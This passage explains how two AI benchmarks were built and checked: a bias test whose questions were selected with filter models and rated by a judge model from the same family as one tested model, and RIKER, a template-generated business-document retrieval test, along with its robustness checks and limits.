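Relevance is high when the person's group should affect the answer, and acknowledgment is high when the model openly discusses the bias. The score is halved if the bias is a refusal to answer for one group. A question needed a fitness of at least 1.8 to pass. With the other two ratings at 1, a bias rating of 3 gives 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92, which passes, while a rating of 2 gives 1.28, which fails. People then removed unsuitable and repetitive questions.

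The researchers used five smaller models as filters and left them out of the final comparison of nine larger models. The ranking of the nine stayed stable when the researchers varied the fitness cutoff. A stricter cutoff keeps only the questions on which the filter models were most biased, so if the selection were distorting the ranking, changing the cutoff should change the ranking too.

The researchers also compared each model's results on questions selected using its own family with its results on questions selected using other families, and found no significant difference. Comparing each model with itself avoids the problem of unequal ability. But only four of the nine models had a relative among the filters, and an average of only about 27 questions per attribute remained from each filter after the human review, so a small family penalty could easily have gone unnoticed. None of the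 filter models took the final test, so the results also don't show how large their own penalty would have been.

GPT-5 showed the least bias overall, but it is closely related to GPT-5-mini, which wrote the questions and rated the answers. To check the ratings, Staab and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 re-rate all the answers to the questions about sex. The two models' ratings differed only slightly, and in both directions, so a lenient judge probably does not explain GPT-5's result. The second rating could not show whether GPT-5 had an advantage because GPT-5-mini wrote the questions.

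### Writing the test from templates

A test builder can avoid the problem by not using a language model to write the questions. In *template-based generation*, a program fills prepared text with names, dates and other facts. LEXam similarly drew wrong combinations of legal statements at random.

Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, used templates to build RIKER, a test of finding information in business documents. It works in this order:

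1. A program invents people, companies and facts and stores them in a database.
2. It writes leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from templates, varying the style, the order of sections and the standard phrases.
3. It generates questions and calculates the keys from the database.
4. It marks the answers by fixed rules, without a judge model.

All the documents draw on the same database, so a sales agent named in a lease can also appear in a sales report and a staff evaluation. This allows questions that need several documents, such as how much rent a landlord collects in total. Other questions are about people who appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer is made up.

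No model can recognize its own writing in these documents or repeat a mistake it made in the answer key. Programming errors could still make the key wrong, but they would not favor a model that shares a generator's misconceptions.

A test written from templates can also be hard. On one such test, the best score fell from 94.7% when the documents filled about 32,000 tokens to 77.6% at about 200,000, though only 11 of the 33 models took the longest version. The difficulty comes largely from the number of documents and the need to combine them.

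To see whether the results depended on the particular documents, Roig generated four sets of documents with different random facts and tested four models on each set. The scores of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each varied by only 1.5 percentage points between sets, those of Qwen3-Coder-480B by 2.5 and those of the much weaker Granite-4-Small by 6.1. Models with clearly different scores stayed in the same order, while DeepSeek and GLM each came first on two sets. But all four sets used the same templates, so a model that was better at handling those templates would have kept its advantage on every set.

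This method makes the documents less realistic. Roig notes that they lack scanning errors, inconsistent formatting, specialist jargon and sources that contradict one another. They are all in English and include only three types of business document. Templates also limit the questions to facts that a program can look up or calculate. A program can easily add up the rents in a hundred leases, but it would struggle to produce the human writer's question about the unknown skull, which requires understanding what a sentence implies.

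Roig therefore claims only that a system that fails on RIKER will also fail on real documents. Even this may be too strong, because a hundred documents built from the same few templates closely resemble one another, and a model that confuses them might do better with real files that are easier to tell apart.
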